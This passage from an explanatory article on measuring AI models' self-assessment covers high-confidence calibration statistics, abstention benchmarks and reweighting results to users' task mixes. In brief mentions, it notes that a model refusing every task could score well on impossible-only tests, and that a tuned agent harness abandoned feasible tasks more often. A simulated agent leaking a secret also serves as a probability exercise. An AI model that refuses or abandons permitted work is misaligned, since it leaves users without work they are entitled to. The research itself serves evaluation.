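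## What tasks far from the boundary can still reveal

People are most likely to act on an answer without checking it when the model reports very high confidence. Someone who leaves an agent unattended because it reports 99% confidence needs to know whether it fails once in 100 attempts or once in 20. Easy tasks can measure this, but tasks the model passes half the time can't, because a model with any self-knowledge would rarely report 99% confidence on them. Easy tasks also make it easier to detect a gap between average confidence and accuracy, which is how school mathematics revealed o3's underconfidence.

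### Checking whether 99% means 99%

An evaluator could fit the calibration regression to harder tasks and extend the curve to 99%, but small errors in the middle of the scale become large ones at the top. Suppose α is 0 and β is 0.8, so the model's confidence is slightly too extreme. Answers given at 60% confidence are then right 58% of the time, a difference that takes about 2,500 answers to detect. Answers given at 99% confidence are right 97.5% of the time, so the model fails 2.5 times as often as its confidence implies. At 99.9% confidence, answers are right 99.6% of the time, and the model fails four times as often as implied. The curve may also change shape near the top, which an evaluator can check only with answers given at high confidence.

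Checking those answers takes a large sample. If a model fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a 1% failure rate, this chance drops below 5% after 299 attempts, so 299 passes in a row rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. Ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995 passes, and ruling out 0.01% takes about 30,000. After n attempts without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to tests for harmful outputs. A model that produces harmful outputs in 0.1% of its replies would have a 73% chance of producing none on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, a widely used test.

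Requiring a perfect record is also strict. A model that fails exactly 0.1% of the time has only a 5% chance of passing 2,995 attempts in a row. If the evaluator only wants to know whether a model is 99% or 99.9% reliable, 628 attempts are enough. Over that many attempts, the chance of failing at most twice is 97% for a 99.9% reliable model and 5% for a 99% reliable one. Telling 99.8% from 99.9% with similar certainty takes about 16,000 attempts.

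Evaluators can reduce these numbers if they know where failures are likely. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. Failures clustered on a few values. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of failures by gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

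Kim and colleagues used a method that learns which values make a model fail and tests versions of a problem with those values more often. To correct for the extra testing, it weights each result by the version's probability under random sampling divided by its probability under the method. In the best case, this matched the precision of random sampling with 1/156 as many model runs. On one problem, where each answer was a majority vote of 16 attempts, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and a small Qwen model 0.061%. On 1,000 random versions of that problem, each model would most likely have made no errors.

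The study measured only failure rates, but clustering also matters when testing confidence. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of questions, and 82% of the failures involve a value that appears in one question in 20. If the model always reports 99.9% confidence, its confidence is accurate on average, but it fails on 1.6% of questions with that value, 16 times the rate its confidence implies. Testing those questions more heavily would reveal this overconfidence in far fewer attempts.

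### Failures on tasks that look solved

A model can also fail on tasks that seem too easy to be worth testing. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. An original was included only if at least three of four people solved it, and people got 91% of the originals right overall.

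Each model tried every question six times. From these attempts, the researchers calculated the chance of getting a question right in one try, at least once in four tries, and in all four tries. The strictest score is the chance of getting all four questions in a family right four times each, which takes 16 right answers in a row.

| Model | One try | At least once in four | Four out of four | All 16 in a family |
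|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single attempt but averaged 86% on the strictest score. Most of that drop comes from the scoring rule, because one failure in 16 attempts fails the whole family of four questions. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures on the four questions were unrelated, its strictest score would have been 77.4%, which is close to the actual 80.5%.

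The value of repeating questions depends on the model. GPT-6 Luna got a large share of the questions right on some attempts and wrong on others, so for Luna this easy exam is a test near the boundary. GPT-6.2 Astra gave about 73 wrong answers in 3,264 attempts, but most of them came from about 11 questions that it got wrong every time. In a test of its confidence, those errors would provide little more evidence than a dozen errors on separate questions.

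The variants are a harder test of self-knowledge than the repeats. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failures had them on only one of the four questions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models got that variant wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, but got the other three questions wrong in only 11 of 324 attempts combined. A model that judged its chances by the type of question would miss this difference, because it would be equally confident about all four.

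Kelly and colleagues scored answers and did not measure confidence, but they did label whether wrong answers expressed doubt. Anthropic's models expressed doubt in 39% of their failed cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. The researchers didn't label right answers, so these figures can't show whether doubt is a sign of error. The failure rates also don't describe everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed. Still, models fail some of the exam's tasks when they have good reason to be confident, so asking for their confidence on each attempt would make the exam a useful test of self-assessment.

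### Tasks that nobody can complete

A model should give an impossible task a 0% chance of success, and researchers don't need to run the task repeatedly to find the pass rate. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, many of which have no definite answer because they lack information, rest on a false premise or concern something unknown. They measured how often each model declined to give a definite answer when it should have. The rate ranged from nearly always, on questions about things nobody knows, to almost never, on a set of medical cases with missing details called MediQ. In two models, extra training in reasoning lowered the rate by an average of 24%.

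A model may be able to recognize an impossible task from its form. *AbstentionBench* includes math problems with everything before the final question deleted. A question like "How many eggs are left?" is obviously incomplete, so a model can decline to answer it without knowing anything about its own abilities. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) had already found that models could easily predict from a question's wording alone whether it had an answer.

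Newer tests are designed to remove such clues. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) makes language puzzles unsolvable by deleting a single example, so each unsolvable puzzle differs from a solvable one only by that example. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) leaves the user's request unchanged but removes the tools that every successful attempt had used.

Even without clues, recognising that a task is impossible for everyone differs from recognising that it is too hard for oneself. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to answer each question, label it flawed or label it beyond their ability. They scored both kinds of refusal with F1, which combines the share of relevant questions a model labels correctly with the share of its labels that are right. On knowledge questions, all 18 models were better at identifying flawed questions than questions beyond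 their ability. Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 for flawed questions and 29 for those beyond its ability, and the small Qwen3-8B scored 70 and 4 with its reasoning mode off.

On mathematics, six of the 18 models showed the opposite pattern, including GPT-5 mini, which scored 60 for flawed questions and 90 for its own limits. The form of the questions may also explain this. The answerable problems were from olympiads, while the flawed ones were school and competition problems with information removed. A model could do well by calling anything that looks like an olympiad problem too hard.

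A model that refuses everything would also do well on a test made up only of impossible tasks, so the test needs possible ones too. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) paired feasible tasks for agents with blocked versions, such as a request to recover 11 records when only five ever existed. On 64 blocked terminal tasks, an agent running GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 but properly abandoned the task for the right reason in only 26. They then searched for a harness that would make the agent better at abandoning blocked tasks. On new customer-service tasks, the chosen harness did not improve results on the blocked ones, and success on the feasible ones fell from 19 of 32 to nine.

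Chen and colleagues also asked the agent for the probability that each task was feasible. Before the search, these probabilities had an AUROC of 0.89 on terminal tasks and 0.63 on customer-service tasks. But a feasible task can still be too hard for the agent, so even a perfect AUROC would not show that the agent can forecast its own success.

### Tasks with known probabilities

Researchers don't need to wait for errors if they know the exact probability of each outcome. For *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) built three simulated worlds in which a model reads a short memo and estimates the chance that a paper will be accepted, a company will default, or an AI agent has leaked a secret.

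The leak shows how the exact probabilities arise. The secret is a letter of the alphabet, and with probability ½ the agent copies it to a fixed position in a file name. Otherwise, the letter there is random. The memo narrows the secret to m letters. If the letter in that position is one of them, its probability is 1/m if the agent leaked the secret and 1/26 if it didn't, so

P(leak) = (1/m) / (1/m + 1/26) = 26 / (26 + m)

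With eight possible letters, the probability is 76.5%. If a model reports 95%, we can tell from one memo that its estimate is 18.5 points too high. We could tell almost nothing from one memo if we knew only the outcome.

Dai and colleagues score the reports by KL divergence, which is zero when every reported probability is exact and grows as they move away from the true probabilities. In the peer-review world, always reporting the overall acceptance rate of 24.1% would be calibrated but would score about 0.36, calculated from the published entropies. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.20 with no worked examples but 0.41 after reading 50 examples with their outcomes, which is worse than always reporting 24.1%. Jev improved from 0.25 to 0.20.

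These scores measure how well a model judges uncertainty about the world, not about its own work. The chance of a leak is 76.5% regardless of which model reads the memo, but the chance of fixing a bug depends on which model is trying, so a stronger model should report a higher number. A model could be excellent at estimating defaults and still be unable to predict which bugs it can fix. LifeEval comes closer to testing self-assessment because the model rates its own guess, but most of the uncertainty is still about when people die. *ProbabilityBench* could test self-knowledge more directly by asking each model how far its estimate is likely to be from the true probability.

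Artificial tasks also cover little of what people ask. *Jev thinks "I don't know'', but doesn't say it* (2026) describes another set of questions with exact probabilities, and lists this narrow coverage as a limitation of its fixed templates.

### From test tasks to everyday use

Tests near the competence boundary don't measure how often users will meet failures, because most users don't choose tasks that the model is about equally likely to pass or fail. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) separates tests that look for faults from tests that estimate how often a user will meet them. In an old study of nine IBM software products, about a third of the recorded faults would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use, so a count of faults can be a poor guide to how often users will meet failures.

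If researchers know a user's mix of tasks, they can reweight the test results by difficulty:

gap in use = Σ (share of the user's tasks at each difficulty) × (confidence − accuracy at that difficulty)

The table applies this to an invented model and two invented users.

| Difficulty | Accuracy | Confidence | Share of test | Share of Ann's tasks | Share of Ben's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 95% | 10% | 90% | 50% |
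| Middling | 50% | 70% | 80% | 8% | 30% |
| Hard | 10% | 60% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| Average overconfidence (points) | | | 21 | 0 | 14.5 |

The model looks 21 points overconfident on the test. On Ann's tasks, its average confidence matches its accuracy, although it is still far too confident on the few hard ones. On Ben's tasks, it is 14.5 points overconfident.

Reweighting assumes that, at each level of difficulty, the model has the same accuracy and confidence on the user's tasks as on the test. Humanity's First Exam gives a reason to doubt this, since a small change to a question can turn a near-certain pass into a near-certain failure. Questions can also be hard for different reasons, as Grimbly's comparison of English and African languages showed. Finally, the test must include every level of difficulty that the user meets, because reweighting cannot recover the results for easy tasks if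 the researchers discarded them all.

Zhao adds that the evidence can stop applying when the model, its settings or the user's needs change. The reweighting also requires knowing how difficult the user's tasks are, which nobody has measured in advance. Researchers would have to estimate this difficulty from other models' results or from features of the tasks, and any error would distort the weights.

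Grading a random sample of Ann's own tasks avoids all these assumptions about difficulty. But a sample of 400 would include about 30 failures, enough for only a rough estimate of how well the model's confidence separates failures from successes.
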